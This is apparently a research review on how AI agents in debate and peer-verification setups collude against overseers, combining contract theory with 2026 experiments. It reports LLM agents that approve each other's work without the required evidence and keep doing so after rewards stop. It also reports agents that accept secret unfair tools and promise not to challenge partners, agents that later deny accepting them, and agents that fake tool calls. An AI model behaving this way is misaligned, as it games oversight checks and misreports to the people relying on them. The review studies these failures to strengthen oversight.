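Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers examine the same piece of software, and each privately finds the job easy or hard with equal probability. Their findings match 80% of the time. A reviewer that found the job easy could gain 2 by claiming it was hard. The overseer adds a bet to each reviewer's pay, so that each gains 1 if their reports match and loses 4 if they don't.

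- An honest reviewer expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 from the bet, so the bet costs neither side anything on average.
- A reviewer that lies while the other is honest expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3, which outweighs the gain of 2.

Even a weak correlation is enough in theory, but the penalty must then be very large. If the findings matched only 51% of the time, the overseer would need a penalty of more than 51 to deter the same lie, and the reviewers would have to be able to bear that loss.

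Collusion ruins this scheme. If both reviewers always say the job was hard, their reports always match, so each wins the bet every time and also collects the extra 2 whenever the job was easy.

This may help explain two results that Che and Kim summarise. Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that a principal could prevent collusion without loss if the agents' private information was uncorrelated. In their 2000 model, where it was correlated, prevention involved a loss. The principal can use one report to test another only if the agents' information is correlated, so collusion can't take away that check when it is uncorrelated. When it is correlated, the principal could reach the ideal outcome if the agents acted separately, but has to settle for less if they can collude.

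Laffont and Martimort show that the outcome approaches full efficiency again as the correlation becomes almost perfect, so the loss isn't greatest for the most similar agents. This result doesn't cover debate between two copies with the same false belief about a question, because the agents in the model are correctly informed about their own preferences, and the principal wants to learn those preferences.

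Che and Kim qualify the pessimistic result. Selling the firm to the agents doesn't work for two agents with correlated information, but it generally works for three or more, under reasonable conditions on how their information is related. The principal can then usually get everything it could have got without collusion, including all the profit the agents would have made from their private information. The method also extends to cases where only some agents collude. If the principal can identify two members of the colluding group, it can deal with any collusion that involves both, provided a further condition holds, which it often does when information is uncorrelated.

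A third reviewer might therefore be more useful than the cost of bribing critics suggested. But these theorems assume that the agents share a common prior. Agents with different priors could add a bet to their side contract and gain from collusion that would otherwise be unprofitable.

### Peer prediction

The overseer of a debate often has no correct answer to compare reports with. Peer prediction rewards honest reports in this situation by scoring them against one another. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain it with the example of customers who review a plumber.

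A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers, and a bad one satisfies 15%. Everyone starts 80% sure that the plumber is good. A satisfied customer then sees an 87% chance that the next customer will be satisfied, while a dissatisfied customer sees a 39% chance. The review site pays a customer only if their report matches another customer's, giving $1.54 if both are positive and $2.62 if both are negative.

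If the other customer is honest, a satisfied customer expects 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 for a positive report and 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 for a negative one. A dissatisfied customer expects $0.60 for a positive report and $1.60 for a negative one. Honest reporting earns $1 more in both cases, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The site can choose a larger margin if customers have more to gain from lying, for example if a rival plumber offers a bribe.

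But honesty isn't the only equilibrium, and it pays the least of these three.

| What both customers do | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | $1.40 |
| Always report good work | $1.54 |
| Always report bad work | $2.62 |

If two customers always report bad work, their reports always match, and neither customer can gain by changing their report alone. Two AI reviewers rewarded for agreeing would have the same incentive to agree on a fixed answer. They wouldn't need side payments or a way to enforce the agreement.

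Jurca and Faltings fix this by making complete agreement less profitable. With at least four agents, the site can compare each report with three or more others and reward a report when all but one of those others match it. Honest customers sometimes produce this pattern, because even a good plumber occasionally does a bad job, but customers who all say the same thing never do. Honesty can then be the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same simple strategy. This is impossible with fewer than four agents, so it wouldn't work for a pair of debaters.

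How much the overseer can achieve also depends on who colludes and what they can do for each other.

| | Colluders can't pay each other | Colluders can pay each other |
|---|---|---|
| Only some agents collude | The overseer can look for payments that make honesty best for each colluder, whatever the others do | The overseer must make sure that lying doesn't raise the colluders' combined pay |
| All agents collude | Honesty can be the only equilibrium, or one that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone | No payment scheme works |

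The last case is hopeless because the agents will choose whichever reports earn the most money in total, true or not, and compensate any agent who loses. Partial coalitions are easier to deal with because the overseer can compare the colluders' reports with honest reports from outsiders.

Jurca and Faltings think side payments would be rare among ordinary customers, since small transfers are a nuisance and points on a website may not be transferable. The main exception is one person who controls many accounts and cares only about their total income, so no money has to change hands. Copies of an AI model would be in the same position if each cared about their total reward. They would also find it easy to coordinate because they have all learned from the same training data, much as the colluders Jurca and Faltings imagine learn a common strategy from a public blog.

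### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a more sophisticated form of peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model was to give its answer, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it. The first model's score is

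log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

A model scores well if its answer helps the expert predict what others will say. The expert can be weak, because predicting an answer may be easier than judging it.

This removes the reward for always giving the same answer if the expert knows what the models are doing. In the plumber example, honest reports score about 0.11 on average with natural logarithms. If everyone always reports bad work and the expert knows it, the expert can predict the second report without help, so the score is 0. But an expert that still expected honest reports would give each of those reports a score of 0.89. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent more, but their proof assumes that all the models and experts share a prior.

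The theorem also covers only answers that depend on what each model privately believes. Two copies might do better by computing the same arbitrary answer to each question, in a way the expert couldn't reproduce. Once the expert noticed that their answers always matched, it could predict either copy's answer perfectly from the other's. With two equally common answers, the average score would be about 0.69, far more than honest answers score in the plumber example. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this kind of strategy.

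A second theorem replaces the common prior with a large, varied group whose priors all come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to fool one expert won't fool the rest. The theorem's guarantee may require a very large group. Two numbers in the theorem measure how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the priors can differ. If these add up to 2, there are four possible answers, and the overseer will tolerate a gain of 0.1 from lying, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts to be 95% sure of the result. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller groups may work in practice.

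The training experiment was much smaller and had four clones of Llama-3.1-8B as participants. Qiu and colleagues trained a model that earlier training had made deceptive to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model it was helping to train. In a separate evaluation, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

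These results are promising for weak overseers, but they provide little evidence about collusion. Qiu and colleagues collected and scored the answers before training began, so the clones couldn't adapt to one another's new behaviour and learn a joint strategy. Clones are likely to share mistakes as well as the prior that the first theorem requires. If they all sincerely believe the same wrong answer, peer prediction rewards them for reporting it.

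## Can the overseer check the evidence?

Peer prediction compares reports with one another because the overseer has nothing better to compare them with. An overseer that can check the evidence behind a report is in a stronger position, and much of the theory of collusion-proof contracts depends on whether it can. Hard information is evidence that a supervisor can hide but can't forge, such as a log that a secure system signs automatically. Soft information is a claim that the overseer can't check, such as a reviewer's statement that it read the code and found no errors. A bribed supervisor with hard information can only hide it, and a large enough reward for reporting it prevents that. With soft information, the supervisor can also invent findings, so a reward for reporting faults pays for false reports as well as true ones.

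In a 2026 experiment, language model agents rewarded for correct verdicts soon approved each other's work without the evidence the rules required. Training that rewarded them for relying on evidence almost eliminated the behaviour, but only in a setting where a computer could check whether the evidence had arrived.

### What goes wrong when a supervisor can invent findings

The model in Baliga shows the difference. Suppose a job costs an agent either 4 or 10, and only the agent always knows which. The overseer wants the job done in either case, so without more information it pays 10. A supervisor sometimes learns that the cost is 4. The agent would pay up to 6 to hide this, but half of any bribe is lost in transfer, so the supervisor would receive at most 3. If the evidence is hard, the overseer can pay the supervisor 3 for it and the agent 4 for the job, a total of 7 instead of 10.

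If the evidence is soft, the supervisor will claim that the cost is low even when it has learned nothing. If the claim is right, the agent works for 4 and the supervisor collects 3. If it is wrong, the agent refuses the job and the supervisor loses nothing.

Baliga solves this by asking the agent as well, since the agent knows what the supervisor has seen. Both report at the same time.

- If both report that the cost is low, the agent gets 4 and the supervisor gets 3.
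- If both report that the supervisor learned nothing, the agent gets 10 and the supervisor gets nothing.
- If their reports differ, neither gets anything.

The agent can't profit from bribing the supervisor to hide a low cost. The agent would gain 6, but the supervisor would give up 3, and delivering 3 to the supervisor costs the agent 6. A supervisor that has learned nothing can't persuade the agent to confirm a low cost either, because the agent would lose at least 6 and the supervisor could offer it no more than 3. The overseer therefore pays the same as with hard information.

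This works only if payments between the two lose value. Otherwise the overseer would have to pay the supervisor 6, and the job would cost 10 again. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but so is both always reporting that the supervisor learned nothing. If the supervisor alone then reported a low cost, the reports would differ and it would earn nothing.

Some evidence falls between hard and soft. In *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, Cont considers evidence that a supervisor can forge only with the agent's help, such as an audit based on records that the audited manager selected. Cont finds that when the supervisor and agent collude, such evidence is no better for the overseer than soft information. The same problem could arise in debate if a proposer planted a real flaw for the critic to find. The judge could confirm the flaw but would learn nothing about how carefully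 the critic checks other answers.

### Why a less informed supervisor can be more useful

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that soft information can be useful even when the supervisor and agent collude, if the supervisor doesn't know everything the agent knows. Tirole had thought that collusion would make it useless. In the paper's model, the supervisor sees a clue about the agent's costs but not the costs themselves. An agent with low costs profits by posing as one with high costs, and it profits more if the supervisor reports that high costs are likely.

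For example, suppose the clue makes low costs 75% likely, and hiding it would be worth 4 to a low-cost agent, so the agent would offer a bribe of at most 4. If the supervisor reports the clue, the overseer matches that bribe by paying it 4 when costs turn out to be low, and fines it 12 when they turn out to be high. The supervisor gets 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0 on average, so the overseer learns about the clue at no cost on average.

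The supervisor would avoid the fine by hiding the clue when costs are high, but it gains nothing on average from doing so, because it has to make its offer to the agent before it knows the costs. If it promises to hide the clue for a high-cost agent, a low-cost agent can pretend to be one, and the supervisor has to pay it another 4 to admit the truth. This costs 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, exactly what the supervisor would save by avoiding the fine.

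A supervisor that knew the costs exactly could hide the clue whenever hiding it benefited the pair, so its reports would be worthless to the overseer. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that, if the supervisor dislikes risk, the overseer gains nothing from a supervisor whose signal is perfect or no better than a guess, and gains most from one whose signal is in between. This is a problem for a debate between two copies of one model, because a copy that reads the same text will know much of what its opponent knows.

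The scheme also needs a supervisor that can pay fines. The supervisor in Cont's model can't pay them, and it is worth having only if its signal is accurate enough and side payments lose value.

The timing of the supervisor's appointment may also matter. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) studies a supervisor whose reports about an agent's effort nobody can check. A supervisor appointed after the work is done is useless, because the pair will send whichever reports pay best. If the supervisor is appointed before the work starts, the overseer can reward both when the project succeeds. The supervisor then wants the agent to work hard, and promises not to extort money from it later. This requires a public sign of success, which a debate doesn't provide if nobody can later settle the question.

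Overseers should also keep dealing with the agent directly. *Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) considers an expert and an agent that already know each other and can decide together whether to take part. In this model, letting the expert manage the agent is never profitable, but consulting the expert while contracting with both usually is. *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision* (Celik, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion in a related model. Mookherjee and colleagues add that the overseer does worse if the expert cares about the agent's welfare, as it might if it were a copy of the agent.

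An overseer may be able to prevent collusion by deliberately keeping the agent ignorant of some payments. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) propose making some payments random and telling only the supervisor how large they are. The agent then has the same problem as someone buying a used car from an owner who knows its faults. If the owner accepts an offer, the car is probably worth less than the buyer hoped. The paper proves that this can prevent collusion entirely, even if the supervisor's signal about the agent is perfect.

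The earlier model of a proposer that pays a critic for its silence shows how this might work in a debate. If both know the reward g for exposing a flaw, the size of g doesn't affect whether they can reach a deal. Suppose instead that g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and G, and only the critic knows it. If the proposer offers p, the critic accepts only when g is below p + b, where b is its outside stake. The proposer can infer that an accepted offer probably bought protection from a small loss, which makes it reluctant to offer much. Its best offer is p = a, its own outside stake, and the critic accepts with probability

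(a + b)/G.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the critic accepts 30% of the time if G is 1, but 3% if G is 10. So larger rewards make deals less likely, as long as the critic can't prove to the proposer how much it would earn. Agents that can read each other's code might still reach a deal.

### Silence is cheap when the judge can't tell

These rewards depend on the judge recognising a flaw when the critic points it out. Suppose instead that the judge accepts a true accusation with probability c and a false one with probability f. The critic takes g from the proposer if the judge accepts its accusation and pays the proposer ℓ otherwise.

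False accusations don't pay if ℓ is at least fg/(1 − f). With the smallest penalty that meets this condition, a true accusation is worth, on average,

cg − (1 − c)ℓ = g(c − f)/(1 − f).

The table gives examples for g = 1 and b = 0.1. Like the earlier model, it is an illustration and doesn't come from a study.

| Judge accepts a true accusation | Judge accepts a false accusation | Value of a true accusation | Payment the critic needs to stay silent |
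|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.10 | None |

With the judge in the last row, a small outside stake is enough to keep the critic silent without any payment. The overseer could compensate with larger rewards and penalties. In the earlier example where 30% of each payment was lost, any g above 0.8 prevented a deal, but with the judge in the fourth row, g would have to exceed 4. If the judge accepts true and false accusations equally often, no reward helps.

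Obfuscated arguments can put the judge in this position. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes how dishonest debaters constructed them in debates between people about physics questions. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has only about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then defends the sub-claim with others chosen in the same way, and repeats the process for those. If the answer is wrong, some of the sub-claims are probably false, but neither debater knows which.

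The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the error. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. The honest opponent's knowledge is soft information that may come from long experience instead of an argument a layperson could follow. A critic paid to stay silent could also claim that it couldn't find the error, and the overseer couldn't easily prove otherwise.

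Better rules can help only up to a point. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find a false claim, where ρ is again the argument's sensitivity to errors and d is the number of levels. If there are three levels and only 50 of 99 papers support the claim at each level, ρ^d is 50^3, or 125,000. To do better, a protocol would need to use some known structure in how people judge.

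### Agents that approve work without checking it

The most direct evidence about language models comes from a game in Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and describes its rules. Two agents work together for ten episodes of five steps each, and they remember everything from earlier episodes.

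1. Each agent uses tools to complete its own task, which may involve analysing code, extracting records or searching data. The system keeps a log of every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters in each message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete, unaltered log.
4. Each agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's work was correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work was right. It also learns which verdicts were wrong.
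5. Each agent writes a private reflection on the result, which stays in its memory.

Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but messages can carry only about 1,000. The log therefore never arrives, and the rules allow only rejection. Agents are instructed to maximise their reward while following the rules, but aren't told that the two conflict.

In 93.6% of runs across ten models, agents began to accept each other's work without the log. Luo and colleagues recalculated the results for ten of the task sequences, counting an episode as collusive if both agents accepted each other's work without the log.

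| Model | Collusive episodes | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

The behaviour developed gradually. Agents usually followed the rule at first, but received feedback that their rejections were wrong. One then wrote in its reflection that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that was still rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection.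 For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero.

### Why a penalty isn't enough

Luo and colleagues show that the game rewards this behaviour. Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.87, about the level in these experiments, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

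A natural remedy is to add an extra penalty, λ, for accepting faulty work. The agent then earns 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for rejecting sound work, and loses 1 + λ for accepting faulty work.

- Accepting earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average.
- Rejecting earns (1 − p) − p on average.

Accepting is therefore better when 2p is larger than (1 − p)(2 + λ). To make rejection better, the penalty must satisfy

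λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Chance that the other's work is correct (p) | Penalty must be larger than |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The better the agents are at their work, the larger the penalty has to be, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The overseer would need to know p, which varies between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty would also let rare mistakes dominate the training signal.

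The models in the game fit this pattern only loosely. The two that solved the most tasks colluded in about 80% of episodes, but Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded more than any other model despite solving fewer tasks than most. Since p was well above one half for all ten models, the incentive alone can't explain why Gemma colluded so rarely.

Blind approval is usually right in this game, but it removes most of the value of the review. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, about 13% of the work was faulty, and the model's agents approved about four fifths of it.

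### Rewarding verdicts for the evidence behind them

PROVE is a training method that rewards a verdict according to whether the agent had the evidence for it.

| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | 1 |
| Complete log didn't arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting, whatever the value of p. But rejecting everything isn't an agent's best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it. A simple program counts the log as received if at least 99% of its 50-character pieces appear word for word in the messages.

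Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. The log could get through the channel in some of these but not in others, so the agents practised both giving and withholding approval.

During training, the agents saw the same points and feedback as before, and only the signal used to update the model was different. The method also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. Without this reward, agents solved fewer tasks and colluded more.

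On ten new task sequences, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one of 100 episodes). The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, down from 87.0%. Luo and colleagues then changed the rules without training the model further.

| Setting | Collusive episodes before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, ten episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% | 0.0% |
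| 100-character messages, six episodes | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 400-character messages, six episodes | 51.7% | 1.7% |

After training, the agents still accepted 92.3% of the time when the complete log arrived, about as often as before, so they hadn't simply learned to reject. Across both kinds of channel, the share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. But when the log could be sent, they still accepted without a complete copy in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. In most of these cases, they had received a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

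Training mainly changed how the agents responded to feedback. After a rejection that was marked wrong in the feedback, the untrained model wrote a reflection relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the trained model. After such a reflection, the untrained model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model.

These results come from one game and one model, and the adapter enforces only one rule. Luo and colleagues expect the method to suit other rules that a program can check, such as approving code only after it passes its tests. They exclude rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and many of a critic's objections in a debate rest on evidence of that kind. An overseer could require critics to supply a failing test or an exact quotation where possible, but no such check exists for an obfuscated argument.

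The agents must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Even complete logs of this kind would be soft information, so Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can't edit.

### Is this collusion?

Shi and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, and it fits definitions based on harm, since both agents gain points while the overseer loses a working check. But it differs from the deals in the rest of the theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each debater gives up something by staying silent and needs the other to do the same. In this game, an agent earns more by accepting whatever the other does, so it needs no agreement, payment or trust.

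One test by Luo and colleagues supports this reading. They paired an untrained agent with a trained one, which accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent still did so in 69.0% of its own, close to its 72.5% with an untrained partner. If it had been trading approvals, it should have stopped when its partner rarely returned them.

But some agents do make agreements. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied 45 pairs that had begun to collude in a version of the game with only code tasks and two rounds of messages. Nine pairs began with an explicit agreement, five using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and four using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, an agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The other 36 pairs, including all 15 that used GPT-6-Luna, started colluding without one. Even the single collusive episode after PROVE training involved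 some bargaining, since one agent had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

If collusion requires coordination, the nine explicit agreements clearly qualify. Most of the others are better described as two agents separately learning to break the same rule. Measures that make colluders distrust each other would do little in those cases, because neither agent depends on the other's promise.

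Changing the conditions that made the rule impossible to follow worked much better. Cahyono told agents that were already colluding that the complete log could now get through, then gave one agent in each pair faulty work. The other agent in each pair was the reviewer, and reviewers accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces. When Cahyono stopped the reward but left the channel unchanged, some pairs kept approving unchecked work.

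## Do AI agents collude only when it pays them?

Arguments from incentives depend on agents doing whatever raises their own reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, count a debate protocol as successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of its game. Meeting this standard helps an overseer only if trained agents play the game for its rewards. Language models often don't behave this way. In experiments, some kept colluding after it stopped benefiting them, and in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, some risked their own tasks to help others. Rewards may therefore protect an overseer less well than the theory suggests. But agents also plan to collude and then fail to, so their deals may be less reliable than sceptics expect.

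### Collusion after the reward stops

In the peer-verification game described earlier, agents learn to accept each other's work without the evidence the rules require, because accepting usually earns points. In October 2026, Cahyono tested whether they stop doing this when the conditions change.

Pairs of agents first played for reward. Once both agents had accepted without the complete log in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's whole history. Cahyono saved 15 histories each for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then resumed each history several times and changed one thing each time, so every comparison began from the same point. The study had 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

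| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and nobody told the agents | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and a notice told the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty came with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
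| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed a reward to start colluding but not to continue. They continued even though the notice in the third row also reminded them that the verification rule still applied. One Gemini agent recalled that a pragmatic approach had earned rewards before, wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted. Leftover instructions don't seem to explain the persistence. When Cahyono also deleted the instruction to maximise reward, GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 59% of episodes.

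Without a reward, accepting gains nothing but also costs nothing. The penalty is a stricter test of whether agents respond to incentives. Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. A correct verdict still earns 10 points, so with the penalty:

- Accepting earns 10p − 10 on average.
- Rejecting earns 10(1 − p) on average.

Rejecting scores 20(1 − p) points more than accepting on average, so it is better if the other agent ever makes mistakes. With p = 0.9, accepting loses 1 point on average and rejecting gains 1. Most pairs still kept accepting.

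Contract theory assumes that agents know the terms, so this isn't quite a fair test of it. When the penalty was unexplained, the agents saw only a lower reward and had four episodes to work out why. But two of the three models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes when the message in the fifth row explained the penalty. For GPT-6-Luna, the explanation accounted for most of the drop in collusion, although the points were the same with and without it. A penalty may therefore work on language models partly as an instruction, which could also help explain why agents in the earlier deposit experiments responded to deposits much smaller than the theory required.

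The figures probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and more reluctant pairs might stop more easily. The task also matters. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told it had stopped.

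### Replacing one of the colluders

If two agents have a deal, replacing one should end it. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory. After the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted without the log, so no pair colluded. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

These agents kept approving the work of a partner that rejected theirs, whereas each agent in Christiano's cookie game stops cooperating once the other stops. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did accept less often than with their old partners, when they had accepted in 88% and 100% of verdicts, respectively. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference, and they didn't mention the change in any of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts.

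If the reward continued, the newcomer gradually learned to accept too. Collusion resumed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono wiped both memories. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding, even with both memories wiped.

Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent this. Collusion resumed in 69 of 90 such runs, and for every combination of models it resumed more often than it started between two fresh agents. It resumed least often between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, in 6 of 15 runs when GPT-6-Luna was the old colluder and 7 of 15 when Gemini was. Mixing models, as Drexler advises, might therefore hinder collusion, but in this game one experienced colluder often brought it back.

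The colluders showed little loyalty to each other. In an exploratory test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if it hadn't. Colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none lied to protect the partner. In another test, an agent admitted that its work might be wrong and asked its partner to accept it in return for an earlier favour. The partner agreed in only 2 of 27 cases.

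Most of these agents therefore seem to have learned a bad habit that they happened to share. An overseer can't end such a habit by making the agents distrust each other, but may be able to find out about it by asking them.

### Where the habit is stored

Wiping all of both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but wiping only part of it often didn't. The table shows how often pairs colluded after the reward stopped without notice and both agents lost one kind of record.

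| What Cahyono removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Gemini pairs that had started with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes without their old messages, compared with 22% for other Gemini pairs. The pairs with an agreement had probably restated it elsewhere, such as in the reasons for their verdicts.

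In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that remembered five colluded in about a quarter of the next five episodes and then stopped, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. This supports Drexler's recommendation to use agents that don't remember earlier interactions. Limiting memory helps less with habits trained into a model's weights, because clearing a transcript doesn't erase them.

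The overseer could also remove the original cause of the collusion. As described earlier, colluding agents rejected nearly all faulty work once the complete log could get through. Agents with no memory of colluding did only slightly better, rejecting all of it.

### Accepting an unfair advantage and using it

Cahyono's agents drifted into collusion through feedback. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents an openly unfair advantage and watched whether they took it. Four agents play a game, and one may choose a partner to share a secret tool with. The tool is either a private channel or a series of strategic hints. The standard offer describes it as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carries no penalty. The tool works only if the partner also agrees.

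Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But Zeng and Rudzicz worded the offer in six ways, and these two models often accepted when the wording was neutral and left out the unfairness. Qwen then accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time.

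Incentives explain only some of this. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but the eight models with downloadable weights behaved as before. Raising ethical concerns about the tool reduced acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models. A warning about possible penalties raised Mixtral-8×7B's acceptance from 0% to 52%, when it should have lowered acceptance further. As in Cahyono's experiment, the wording of a rule sometimes mattered more than what the agent stood to lose.

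Accepting a tool didn't always lead to collusion, because the partner could refuse. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30% of its channels and 3% of its hint tools became active. It usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude turned it down. One refusal blocks a deal between two agents, which gives some support to Drexler's case for mixing models.

Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, to test what agents do with an active tool. One of the games was Liar's Bar, in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim. A player who lets a partner's bluff pass is much like a critic who stays silent about a flaw.

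Colluders challenged 30.7% of the time after getting the private channel, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of the 1,869 private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. These agents made deals, largely kept them and gained from them, as the sceptics would predict. But two players in a four-player game can both gain at the others' expense, while two debaters with strictly opposed rewards can't, because there is no other player to take points from.

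Zeng and Rudzicz also offered the channel and the hints to four newer models, but did not test how they would play. When the offer mentioned unfairness, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time. GPT-5.5 accepted the channel 10% of the time and the hints 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both tools, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints. With neutral wording, all four models accepted the channel every time.

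Some of these models later denied having accepted. They did so in 72 of 456 follow-up tests, almost always when the observer supposedly couldn't check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that situation, although it usually denied accepting fair tools too. Asking agents about collusion may therefore work only if the overseer can check their answers, though Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents answered honestly.

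### Planning to collude without doing it

Agents may plan to collude but fail to carry out the plan. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, call this "collusion on paper". They study teams of agents that are supposed to share a goal, such as dividing up software tasks. The agents discuss the options, and then each chooses a task. A formula scores every possible set of choices, so the researchers can measure how collusion affects the result as well as what the agents say.

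They use two measures based on regret. The team's overall regret is

F(x*) − F(x),

where F(x) is the team's score for the choices it made, and F(x*) is the best score it could have achieved. An individual agent's regret is how much more that agent could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders.

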